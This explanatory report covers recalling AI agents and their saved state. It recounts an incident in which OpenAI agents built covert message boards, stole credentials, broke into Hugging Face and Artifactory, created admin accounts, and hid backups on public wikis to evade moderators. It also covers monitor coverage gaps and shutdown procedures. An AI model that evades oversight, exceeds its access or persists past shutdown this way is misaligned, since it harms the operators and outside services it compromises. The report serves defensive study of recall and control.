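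In one case, an agent passed its work to a successor. About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent with the same task as the board's founder introduced itself there. Because the new agent had a much larger budget and could run for longer, the founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The successor concluded from the file that it could skip a check the founder had already made. It later gave other agents hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it.

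Some sandboxes crashed and returned to an earlier state, which erased the agent's memory of what had happened since. Its messages remained on the board, and agents apparently began to back up their notes there for this reason. Unlike an agent restored from an ordinary snapshot, these agents could look up what had happened in the meantime. A few agents also left scripts that posted to the board after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running.

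At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed these runs, because the agents had not been discussing that many budgets would run out together. They do not know the cause, and OpenAI's report does not mention the event.

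Stopping the coordinators sharply reduced activity, but the attack continued for more than a day. The remaining agents copied private source code from Hugging Face at 00:50 on 13 July, and another agent became an important coordinator that day.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. Some agents were still running and could still read the board, where one reported that a stolen credential no longer worked.

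A later set of agents found the second board after 13 July. They adopted the first group's method of signing messages so that readers could check who had sent them. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this later group, because the period they had agreed with OpenAI ended on 13 July. The case still shows that a working practice passed to new agents after most of the original runs had ended.

The board was also useful for finding the agents. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in, but these contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. A search for runs that mentioned the main board then produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The two sets together covered a little over 90 per cent. To check this, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and found the action that had written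 93 of them. A recall team that searches only for harmful acts may miss most of the activity. Searching for every agent that used a shared store can find agents that did nothing conspicuous, but only if the team knows about the store.

Reading the store was harder than finding its users. The investigators identified 5,855 files, which agents had split into more than a million fragments, and could reassemble 4,489 of the files. They opened or ran far fewer. Separating harmless facts from plans and credentials before releasing a store could take a great deal of work, so quarantining the whole store is a more realistic first step.

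### What a different model found on 19 July

The clearest case of inherited memory came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign its credentials. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation found key material left over from the earlier activity in a readable part of the service, together with code for using it. They used both to regain administrator access.

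The second group ran on a model that OpenAI had not used in the earlier attack. It belonged to the same family as Astra, the company's next model, but had gone through different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Nobody had restored an old session. The new agents could create fresh credentials as needed, so cancelling the ones in use would not have kept them out unless OpenAI also replaced the key.

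This is stronger evidence than most of the memory experiments offer, because OpenAI traced specific leftover files to a specific result in a real system. It does not show how often agents would find such files, or whether the second group would have gained the same access without them.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 that day. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a store in OpenAI's cloud systems and took control of one of the machines that ran Artifactory. At 16:48, an agent created an administrator account. Anyone who knew its password could have used it until responders deleted it at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

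### Ten days of finding what was left

In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six pods that models had created, disabled 311 repositories (storage areas in Artifactory) that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. These figures include only what the responders found, and OpenAI does not say how they searched or how they decided they had finished. It estimates that one repository held at least 95 per cent of the agents' messages in Artifactory up to 13 July. Most of the 311 repositories therefore probably held little, but even a nearly empty one could contain a working credential.

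OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from starting, so that neither colleagues nor automatic systems could launch it again. It began to rebuild the compromised machines and eventually removed Artifactory from the environment where the agents ran. Agents had also been storing files in a stranger's account at an outside hosting company that OpenAI does not name. OpenAI had to arrange for those files to be preserved as evidence and removed from public view.

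OpenAI then widened the recall from one evaluation to a family of models. By 23 July, it had locked the weights and had received reports that all work with the family had stopped. On 25 July, it stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) for the main model and models derived from it. OpenAI does not explain why it took this second step if all work had already stopped. Either some work was still going on after the reports of 23 July, or the second step covered models that the first had left out.

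On 29 July, six days after the family had supposedly stopped, OpenAI shut down one more model checkpoint from it. OpenAI describes this checkpoint as "low-traffic". A model that handles few requests barely shows up in usage records, so a team that starts with the busiest systems will tend to find it last. OpenAI has not published how it found the checkpoint or what the checkpoint was doing.

OpenAI moved the family's weights to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and began to replace the encryption keys. This is close to a quarantine. The word "available" leaves open whether other copies existed that nobody could reach or had thought to look for.

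One model involved in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed in use. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 5 per cent of the participating agents to this model, which OpenAI also sells to customers. OpenAI argues for treating it differently because customers use it with safeguards that these evaluations lacked. OpenAI later found that the instructions and harness of its public product could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. If that result holds up, withdrawing the unsafe configuration may be enough, but a recall would then need a list of configurations as well as models.

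### What outsiders could check

The outside visit provides good evidence for events up to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, made their own count of the messages and spoke at length to nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI is the main source for the removals and shutdowns, although it says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. OpenAI's response was outside the visitors' agreed scope, and they did not see the company's report before publication.

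OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the visitors' report. The visitors say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this influenced some drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

The records also have gaps. The visitors saw only one transcript from before the July rebuild and none from the events of 19 July. OpenAI copied the board for them on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access and could have changed it. The visitors found no sign of successful changes, but at least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified in what looked like small, obvious tests.

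There was so much material that the visitors relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of it. They caught it making mistakes and sometimes adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. The message counts are probably about right, because they come mainly from fixed text patterns and depend less on the model's judgement.

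Neither account proves that nothing survived. Anyone reading OpenAI's internal reports after 23 July would have believed that the whole model family had stopped, and the public record would not reveal a similar omission after 29 July. To check for one, an outsider would need access to OpenAI's storage and usage records, not just transcripts the company has selected.

### Training as a possible third route

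The second board suggests that an agent's work may outlast a recall in a third way, besides resumption and inherited memory. Training may change the weights so that later instances tend to do the same thing without reading what earlier ones wrote.

The main model was being trained in May and June, when agents could use the first board. The training used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. If an agent found an answer it lacked in another agent's note and scored well, the training could have strengthened the model's habit of looking for such notes. Clearing Artifactory on 5 July removed the notes but could not have changed the model's weights. Agents running on this model then built the new board.

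OpenAI's later review of the training supports part of this explanation. In one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI concludes that training reinforced the behaviour and probably made the model more likely to think of a message board during the July evaluations. It suspects that the habit began with legitimate training in which agents worked together through an approved tool.

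There is weaker evidence that the model had learned about this particular board. The founder of the main board seems to have worked out the idea in steps, first noticing that it could create entries, later realising that other agents were using the same service, and only then trying to contact them. An agent that remembered the first board would presumably have needed less time. The circumstances had also hardly changed. The agents again faced tasks they could not solve and shared one of the few services they could reach, which might have been enough to produce a second board even if training played no part.

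The search for runs connected with the main board found 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of runs launched with each model is not public, so the internal model's higher count could simply mean that OpenAI ran it more often.

A better test would compare a model checkpoint from before May with later ones, on the same tasks and with an empty package service. If the later ones built boards much more often, training would be the likely cause. Further runs could then separate the effect of the first board from the effect of the rest of the training. OpenAI would have to take the weights out of restricted storage to run this test. It told Wijk and colleagues that not even its own researchers could use the model.

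For now, it is reasonable to think that training strengthened a general tendency to communicate in this way, but the idea that it also preserved a memory of the first board is speculation. Even with only the general tendency, a recall would have to cover the model checkpoint and any models derived from it, as OpenAI's order of 25 July did. It might also have to cover training data that the model had produced for other models, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this.

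### Notes on public websites

Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had also been leaving notes on DseWiki, a largely abandoned German wiki for programmers. The agents were working on a timed test and exchanged answers there. Four outside researchers made this public on 4 September. They had considered which kinds of website agents might be able to write to, then searched such sites for traces.

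Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports more than 15,000 edits. The number of names only roughly indicates the number of instances, because the agents chose their own names and one agent could have used several.

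*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) includes a timeline of what happened when someone deleted the agents' notes but could not stop the agents. A moderator cleaned up the wiki on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they made backup copies under names that would come last.

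Edits to the wiki stopped on 22 June. Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down, but the company's August report on the Hugging Face incident does not mention the wiki. A last burst of edits on a different topic followed on 1 and 2 July. Willison leaves open whether training had taught later agents to go to this wiki.

Other sites soon turned up. Fortune (2026) described nearly 30 edits on a chemistry teacher's wiki and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. It also reported that a public log of visits to a Vanderbilt University website contained agents' queries and one user's access key. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding more sites. Each discovery meant that the previous list of places where agents had stored data was incomplete. The access key shows that such a list must also include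 places where agents left data by accident.

OpenAI can block its own agents from known sites and ask the owners to delete the notes, but other people already have copies. The researchers published the data they had collected, and Willison turned it into a 68-megabyte database that anyone can download. Other people can now check the findings, but an agent with internet access could also read the notes, which a quarantine is supposed to prevent.

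### A quick alert, a slow stop and a search of old logs

In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged another run within 12 minutes. The company says staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. A delay that long can matter, since on 19 July agents had read the 956 secrets within two hours and 40 minutes of the first alert.

The September case also affects how much weight to give OpenAI's August claim that its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the claim is about when the team would have been alerted, not when the agents would have stopped. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the run continued. OpenAI has since announced stricter rules for stopping runs and is developing tools that can halt evaluations across the company.

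OpenAI has also searched its records of past training and evaluation, using newer monitoring methods on millions of runs, and found the earlier cases of agents communicating during training. The company had adjusted its monitoring to detect behaviour it knew from the incident, so the search is better suited to finding similar behaviour than an unfamiliar kind of store. In its August report, OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents in training and evaluation.

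People inside OpenAI disagreed about how far the search should go, according to a Reuters report that Willison quotes. Four people told Reuters that some investigators wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of activity, and that others, including legal advisers, resisted. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged investigation of the wiki incident. Reuters also reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before the outside researchers published their findings.

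## Surveys and scans of how many agents go unlisted

OpenAI needed ten days to find the last known model checkpoint in its recall, although the agents were its own. Other organisations often build their agents from several companies' products. The evidence on how well these organisations track their agents comes mostly from surveys. Companies that sell software for finding or controlling agents paid for many of these surveys.

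### What organisations report

The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit that promotes good practice in computer security, ran three online surveys of IT and security staff. Strata Identity sponsored the earliest (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), Token Security sponsored *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), and Aembit sponsored *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026). All three companies sell identity software, which controls what people and programs may access, and each helped write the questionnaire for its survey. The Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers.

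The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed larger companies for *Agents Without Guardrails* (2026), sponsored by Cequence, which sells software for controlling agents. Two other surveys had no such sponsor. The professional association ISACA (2026) polled auditors, security staff and similar specialists. The consultancy EY and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed senior leaders in business and government, as reported in EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).

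| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Strata | 285, September–October 2025 | The organisation keeps a real-time registry or inventory of its agents | 21% |
| | | It can reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in all environments | 28% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token | 418, January 2026 | It discovered previously unknown agents in the past year | 82% |
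| | | It has a formal process for retiring agents | 21% |
| | | They are highly confident that it fully retires its agents | 19% |
| Baron for Aembit | 228, January 2026 | No team clearly owns decisions on how agents log in and what they can access | 9% |
| EMA for Cequence | 202 at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, published August 2026 | The organisation has an automated, central inventory of agents | 53% |
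| ISACA | More than 3,400, 2026 | It has a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems | 12% |
| EY, in EconoTimes | 1,754, published December 2026 | It could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately | 65% |

The share of organisations with a good inventory is 21 per cent in one survey and 53 per cent in another. With random samples of these sizes, the margins of error would be about 5 and 7 percentage points, so chance would not explain the gap. Practice may have improved in the months between the surveys, and large companies may keep better lists. The wording probably matters too, because "automated" is an easier standard than "real-time". A program that compiles a list once a week is automated, but it would miss an instance that ran for ten minutes between updates.

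EMA concluded that 47 per cent of organisations can't reliably list their agents. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, this includes the 18 per cent that keep their inventory by hand, without whom the figure would be about 29 per cent. A manual list might be adequate for a company with six long-lived agents, but not for one whose agents start subagents all day.

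Token's software discovers agents, and its survey asked whether organisations had found any they didn't know about. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced the result under a headline saying that 82 per cent of enterprises "have unknown AI agents", but the figure is the share that had ever found one. It would count any company that has since listed the agents it found, and omit any that has never looked. The true share with unlisted agents could therefore be lower or higher.

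In the same survey, 68 per cent of respondents had high confidence in their visibility into agents, and 82 per cent had found an unknown agent. If everyone answered both questions, at least 50 per cent were in both groups (68 + 82 − 100 = 50). The Alliance treats this overlap as a contradiction, though someone who has just searched for agents and corrected the list has some reason to feel confident. But 41 per cent had found unknown agents more than once, so for many organisations one search had not been enough.

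The survey does suggest where to search. Respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation or scripts (51 per cent) and on language-model platforms (47 per cent). Forty per cent found them in software subscriptions with built-in automation, and 40 per cent in workflows written by developers. Purchase records would reveal some of the subscriptions but probably few of the scripts.

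### Owners and retired agents

None of these figures measures how many organisations know who owns each agent. Baron's respondents named the team that decides how agents log in, and 28 per cent said security, 21 per cent development or engineering, and 19 per cent IT. A company can know which team decides this and still have many agents whose makers have left.

The two surveys' results are closer on tracing an agent's actions to a person, if one leaves out Baron's respondents who only "somewhat" agreed. In Baron's survey, 69 per cent agreed that they could trace an action back to its context or initiator, but only 25 per cent agreed strongly. In Strata's survey, 28 per cent could do so reliably in all environments.

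The surveys differ even more on credentials. Baron found that agents use shared or generic service accounts at 43 per cent of organisations and a human user's identity at 31 per cent, though respondents could choose more than one answer. Only 3 per cent of respondents in EMA's survey said that agents shared or inherited credentials, according to *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026). EMA seems to have asked about the organisation's rule, and 32.2 per cent said they required a unique identity for each agent but did not consistently enforce this. Some of those agents presumably share accounts too.

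Shared accounts make a recall harder whatever their exact number, because disabling one also stops the other programs that use it.

Organisations do more when they introduce an agent than when they retire it. In Token's survey, 59 per cent had clearly documented what their agents were for and 68 per cent reviewed their agents' permissions, compared with the 21 per cent that had a formal retirement process. Having a formal process doesn't prove that anybody withdrew the credentials, though, and a careful administrator may withdraw them without one. EMA reports that 30 per cent of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely or discontinued, and that many of these had received credentials and production access and were never fully cleaned up.

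People's confidence that they can stop an agent depends partly on who is asked. In EY's survey of senior leaders, 65 per cent said they could stop an agent immediately, while 56 per cent of ISACA's specialists did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. The questions differ, since ISACA asked about all AI systems. EY also found that only 6 per cent had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents, so most of the leaders who felt able to stop an agent at once must have been thinking of one they already knew about.

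The sponsors of these surveys benefit from results that make the problem look large. Self-reporting makes it look smaller, because respondents can't report agents they don't know about. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### Counts that don't depend on self-report

Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* that about 76 per cent of the enabled agents had not run in the past 60 days, and 44 per cent had not run in 180. The unused agents still had their credentials and connections. Some agents run only once a quarter, so 180 days without a run is better evidence of abandonment than 60.

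Arrakis counted enabled agents, meaning those that somebody had set up and not switched off. A dormant agent has no running instance, so a recall team that looked only for running instances would miss it, but the agent can still start one. About a quarter of the dormant agents would start when a request arrived from outside the organisation, without checking who had sent it. Of every 1,000 enabled agents, roughly 760 are dormant, and an outsider might be able to start about 190 of those.

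Arrakis also found that 19 per cent of agents used keys and tokens that never expired and were written into the agents' settings, like the release checker's permanent publishing token. Its chief executive, Tal Baron, says "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". The company sells security for agents and had data only on its own customers, who may differ from other organisations. It could also measure idle time only for agents that its software detected.

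SC Media's *Orchid Security adds AI agent controls to identity platform* (2026) reports that Orchid Security, another seller of identity software, found that two-thirds of nonhuman accounts had been created inside individual applications, where standard identity tools can't manage them. The figure covers accounts used by programs of every kind, not just agents. Still, a recall team that relies on the central login system could miss the accounts an agent uses inside an application.

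An internet scan sends requests to many addresses and counts the machines that reply the way a known agent program would. Unlike a survey, it doesn't rely on people to remember or admit anything. But it counts hosts, and one host might run twenty agents or have the program installed with no agent running. A host that changes its address can appear twice, and the scan misses agents behind a company firewall. Searching for traces, such as the notes on the German wiki, shows where agents have written but not how many agents there are.

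Public indexes of agents normally list products, so a product with a million users gets a single entry. US federal agencies publish inventories of their uses of AI. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 inventories for the 2022 fiscal year. Two included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. Another GAO audit found that the Small Business Administration first published an inventory in March 2026, although the requirements had been in development since 2020. Officials could not say why it had taken so long, because documentation was missing and staff had left. A list of agent instances that may exist for only minutes is much harder to keep than these inventories, which change slowly and which agencies had an official duty to compile.

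Applied to the release checker at 3 p.m., just before the engineer stops it, these methods would give different totals:

| Method | Unit | Count for the release checker |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Organisations | 1 |
| Public index | Products | 0, because the company built it for its own use |
| Government-style inventory | Uses of AI | 1 |
| Account count | Accounts that programs use | 1 or 2, depending on whether its two tokens belong to one account |
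| Count of enabled agents | Agents as somebody set them up | 1, or 2 if the nightly job has its own settings |
| Internet scan | Hosts reachable from outside | 0, unless the server is open to the internet |
| Usage records | Requests to the model | Perhaps several hundred |
| Process list | Instances | Up to 3 |

There is no fixed ratio for converting one of these units into another. None of the counts includes the memory folder, and by 4 p.m. the number of instances has fallen to zero while most of the other counts haven't changed.

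### How much AI companies monitor

Companies that build models also use agents for programming, training and evaluation. OpenAI says that before July 2026 it monitored many of its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs and "a significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents. The monitoring software checked the agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says it did not run these monitors on the evaluations behind the July incident, so they did not cover the agents it later had to recall.

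Two outsiders then checked how far the monitoring reached. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe a three-week exercise that began on 21 July. They had access to OpenAI's internal code and the monitors' settings, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*, reports their estimates:

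- 99.2 per cent of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring.
- For agents using the Responses API internally, with models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, the share was roughly 75 to 94 per cent, and the true figure could lie outside that range.

"Eligible" traffic is traffic the system was supposed to cover, whether or not the monitor recognised a problem or a person read the alert. The exercise also uncovered weaknesses, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

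Measuring coverage by share of traffic can also overstate the share of instances covered. Suppose 900 monitored instances send 100 requests each and 100 unmonitored instances send 10 each. The monitoring then covers 90,000 of 91,000 requests, or 98.9 per cent, but only 90 per cent of the instances. The last model checkpoint that OpenAI found in July was a "low-traffic" one, and missing such a checkpoint would barely change the percentage of traffic covered.

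OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, the rule covers all tool use. Rein and Kaufman assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, so their estimates don't show how well OpenAI follows the new rules.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that, for its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge. Such agents would by definition be missing from the company's inventory.

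The incidents METR collected for the report are somewhat reassuring. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* judges that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases, provided the companies applied it. It can't rule out much worse incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. Of the 24 cases from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split probably reflects what each company publishes more than whose agents misbehave most.

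### Running instances and memory stores

The surveys do not count running instances. Strata's respondents estimated how many agents they had deployed, and 58 per cent put the number between 1 and 100. The Cloud Security Alliance itself says the answers reflect confusion about what an autonomous agent is. A questionnaire for 2027, *AI Agent Security & Identity*, defines agents as "automated, non-human systems acting on behalf of users or processes", which would include a nightly backup script with no language model. Respondents who run three instances of one agent would also have to guess whether to count them as one agent or three.

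A company could estimate how many of its instances are unlisted from the overlap between two lists of instances covering the same short period. Knowing that 53 per cent of large companies have an automated inventory doesn't help with this estimate.

Even less is known about memory stores. Baron's list of ways to cut off an agent includes disabling its identity (49 per cent), revoking its session tokens (49 per cent) and shutting down its computing environment (42 per cent). The first two leave all memory files and transcripts in place. Shutting down the environment may destroy files on that machine, but on some services it creates a snapshot. Finding out what an agent wrote elsewhere requires a record of its actions, and just over 46 per cent of respondents to EMA's survey could not easily produce a complete record for a single agent over the previous 30 days.

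Organisations could learn more by testing a sample of their own agents than by answering another survey. A company might pick 20 retired agents at random, then check whether any of their credentials still work and whether any current agent can read their notes. Even if all 20 passed both checks, up to 14 per cent of the company's retired agents could still fail, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The test would also miss any agents that were never on the company's list.

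## Procedures for recalling instances and their saved state

A company can only check the retired agents it knows about, so the most useful preparation for a recall is to list each agent when it starts. If the company's systems block unlisted agents from running, a recall team will already have a list to work from. The team still has to work through it in an order that doesn't trigger new activity.

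### No entry, no computing power, no credential

A register is an inventory that other systems consult before they let an agent run or act. If registration is a condition of running, a launch could work like this:

1. A person, a schedule or another agent asks the register for permission to start an instance, giving the task, the model and the owner.
2. The register creates an entry with a new identifier and an expiry time.
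3. The software that allocates machines checks the entry before it starts the harness.
4. The service that issues credentials checks the entry too, and issues none that outlast it.
5. An instance that needs more time asks for a renewal. The register refuses if somebody has recalled the agent.

Government guidance so far mainly covers credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, tells organisations to keep a trusted registry, deny access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't in it, and periodically compare it with the agents that are running. It does not require agents to be registered before they can get computing power, so an unregistered agent could still run and leave notes for other agents, though it couldn't open the organisation's databases.

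China is planning to register agents nationally. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes a Chinese government guide that calls for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, interfaces and certification. Chinese standards bodies are also working on separate identifiers for an agent package and for each instance. Such a platform would help identify an agent's developer, but a recall team would still need the company's own records of memory files and tokens.

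A company can refuse computing power only on machines it controls. If an employee runs an agent on a laptop with a personal account, the register can deny it access to company systems but can't stop it from running. Subagents that run inside their parent's process don't request a machine, so the harness has to register them. If it doesn't, they work with the parent's credentials and lose access when the parent does. The rule also fails if an agent takes over the system that enforces it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained that kind of control and created their own pods and administrator accounts.

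### What the register records

The table shows a possible entry for the release checker's main instance.

| Field | Example | Use in a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | RC-0412, started at 11.40 a.m. on server 3 | Shows what to stop and where |
| Model checkpoint and configuration | Model version, harness version and instructions | Finds other instances with the same fault |
| Parent | The company's release system | Finds subagents, whose entries name RC-0412 as their parent |
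| Owner | A named engineer and a deputy | Gives the team someone who knows what depends on the agent |
| Memory stores | Shared memory folder, scratch directory | Shows what to quarantine and which other agents read it |
| Snapshots | Sandbox snapshot from noon, at the hosting service | Shows what somebody could restore |
| Schedules | Nightly job at 2 a.m. | Shows what could start the agent again |
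| Credentials | Names of the code token and publishing token, and of the services that issued them | Shows what to cancel and where |
| Expiry | 5.40 p.m. | Shows when the register's permission ends without a renewal |

The entry should name credentials without containing them, because otherwise anyone who reads the register can use them. The entry must also be kept after the instance ends, or the team loses its list of what the instance left behind.

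Agents must not be able to edit these entries. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), a design from Australia's national science agency, requires this for records of the work that agents start or delegate. A faulty agent might delete a subagent's entry or extend its own expiry to avoid shutdown or because the entry blocked its task. It might also do so because somebody asked. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs "while you are at it", and it does both. The agency recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete a log until a person has approved it.

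An agent's own actions determine where its notes and snapshots end up, which makes them hard to track. The hosting service can add an entry to the team's records when it takes a snapshot, the storage service can add one when an instance first writes to a folder, and the issuer can add one when it grants a token. Outside websites won't report anything, so to find copies there, the team depends on a protected log of the agent's tool calls.

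It also helps to separate an agent's identity from its instances. The identity is a lasting entry with an owner and permissions, and the instances run under it. The team can then withdraw permission once, from the identity, and use the instance entries to find what is still running. Sharma and Shah's Agent Operating System, a draft design for running agents across many machines, supports this separation by having one part decide who may do what and another start, schedule and manage the agents. When an agent delegates work, it can't pass on more permission than it has, and each permission it passes on has a named parent, an expiry and a way to revoke it.

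The same design can reroute work, which could undermine a recall. Users request a capability, such as a case summary, and the system chooses an agent or model to provide it. If the result fails a check, the system may retry, switch to another provider or send the work to another region. If a team stops one agent, a different agent might therefore do the same faulty task unless the recall also covers the request.

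### Credentials that expire with the job

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete and, for high-impact actions, issuing them only when they are needed. Casper and Mindermann add that an agent should not be able to transfer its credentials. They also point out that some systems create, clone and destroy agents so quickly that permanent credentials are unworkable.

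Some cloud companies already sell parts of this. Google Cloud ties an agent's identity to the environment where it runs, so a stolen credential should be useless elsewhere. That would also help protect against misuse of a token left in an old note or snapshot. The permanent keys that Arrakis Security found suggest that many organisations are still far from this.

When an agent's short-lived credentials come up for renewal, the issuer has to check whether somebody has recalled the agent. An agent with one-hour tokens and a ten-hour job, for example, needs nine renewals and therefore nine checks. If the issuer renews without checking, the token is permanent in practice. A job can also outlast the session of the person who authorised it. Casper and Mindermann advise organisations to decide in advance whether the agent's credentials should then expire, pass to someone else or require new approval.

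Cancelling a credential doesn't always take effect at once. If a service checks a token at 3.05 p.m. and caches the result for 15 minutes, it will accept the token until 3.20 even if the issuer cancels it at 3.08. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that keeps using cached permissions after an attacker has compromised one of its components. The directorate recommends checking every request with a central service, much as the Nexus platform rechecks permissions before each action.

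### The order of a recall

Lu's design includes a coordinated shutdown procedure for agents under evaluation. The evaluation environment records the work that each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. When a stopping condition is met, a shutdown controller uses these records to find the related work. It then cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access.

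Stopping an agent can trigger a new task. Lu gives the example of a program that launches a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The controller has to disable that task before stopping the agent. Such a program does not necessarily mean the agent is scheming, since engineers routinely use the same arrangement to restart crashed services.

Lu reports no test of coordinated shutdown and acknowledges that it affects only activity still under the evaluator's control. Shutdown may not be able to reverse changes an agent has already made to another organisation's system or retrieve information it has sent there.

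A full recall also has to deal with saved state, unlisted remains and the decision to start again. With those added, a reasonable order is:

1. Define the group. One person writes down which instances, configurations and stores the recall covers, because everyone else will work from that definition.
2. Block new starts. Until the register refuses them, the list can grow while the team works through it.
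3. Disable restarts, schedules and tasks that react to an agent's silence. Otherwise, stopping the instances may set them off.
4. Revoke access at the services that issued it. This also limits instances and copies that the team hasn't found.
5. Stop the instances, starting with the parents. A parent that loses a subagent may try to do its work another way.
6. Quarantine snapshots, memory stores and transcripts. Running instances could still have changed them, so a copy taken earlier might be incomplete.
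7. Search for unlisted remains in process lists, bills, storage logs and issuers' records. With every listed instance stopped, any new activity under the agent's identity must come from something the team missed.
8. Check again later, using a different method. The interval should be long enough for the agent's regular schedules to come round.
9. Allow a restart, with a named person's approval.

Quarantine sometimes has to begin before all instances have stopped. If agents outside the group read the same memory store, they could pick up the recalled plan in the meantime, so the team should cut off their access to the store when it revokes the recalled agent's access.

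Investigators may also want a copy of an instance's memory before anyone stops the instance. The copy is a new snapshot, so it belongs in quarantine from the start and needs an entry in the register.

Lu's idea of an independent verifier is useful for the second check. The verifier uses separately collected evidence, such as a record of network traffic, to judge whether a safety control worked, instead of the control's own report. This doesn't require understanding the agent's task. A simple program can check whether a process is still running, even if nobody on the team could do what the process is doing.

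After OpenAI resumed its evaluations in July 2026, agents rebuilt their message board, which shows what can go wrong when a restart comes too soon. OpenAI was more cautious with the later restart. At the end of August, it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) supports parts of this order. These US agencies for technical standards, intelligence and cyber defence list ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They place evidence collection just before the shutdown of undesired activity, and call for organisations to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. They define a "control incident" as one in which neither the operator nor an attacker directed the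 agent's actions. An agent that followed an attacker's planted instructions would fall outside this definition, but its operator would need much the same recall.

### When to cut access before stopping

Cutting access first is usually safer. It takes effect at the services the agent could harm, even if the team's list of instances is incomplete. It also gives the agent less time to react, for instance by backing up its memory, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. For a related reason, Lu recommends keeping monitoring findings from agents, which might otherwise change their behaviour or conceal what they can do.

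Cancelling the key that the harness uses to reach the model prevents every instance that depends on it from taking another step, including unlisted ones. Scripts that are already running will continue. Any other agents that share the key will stop too.

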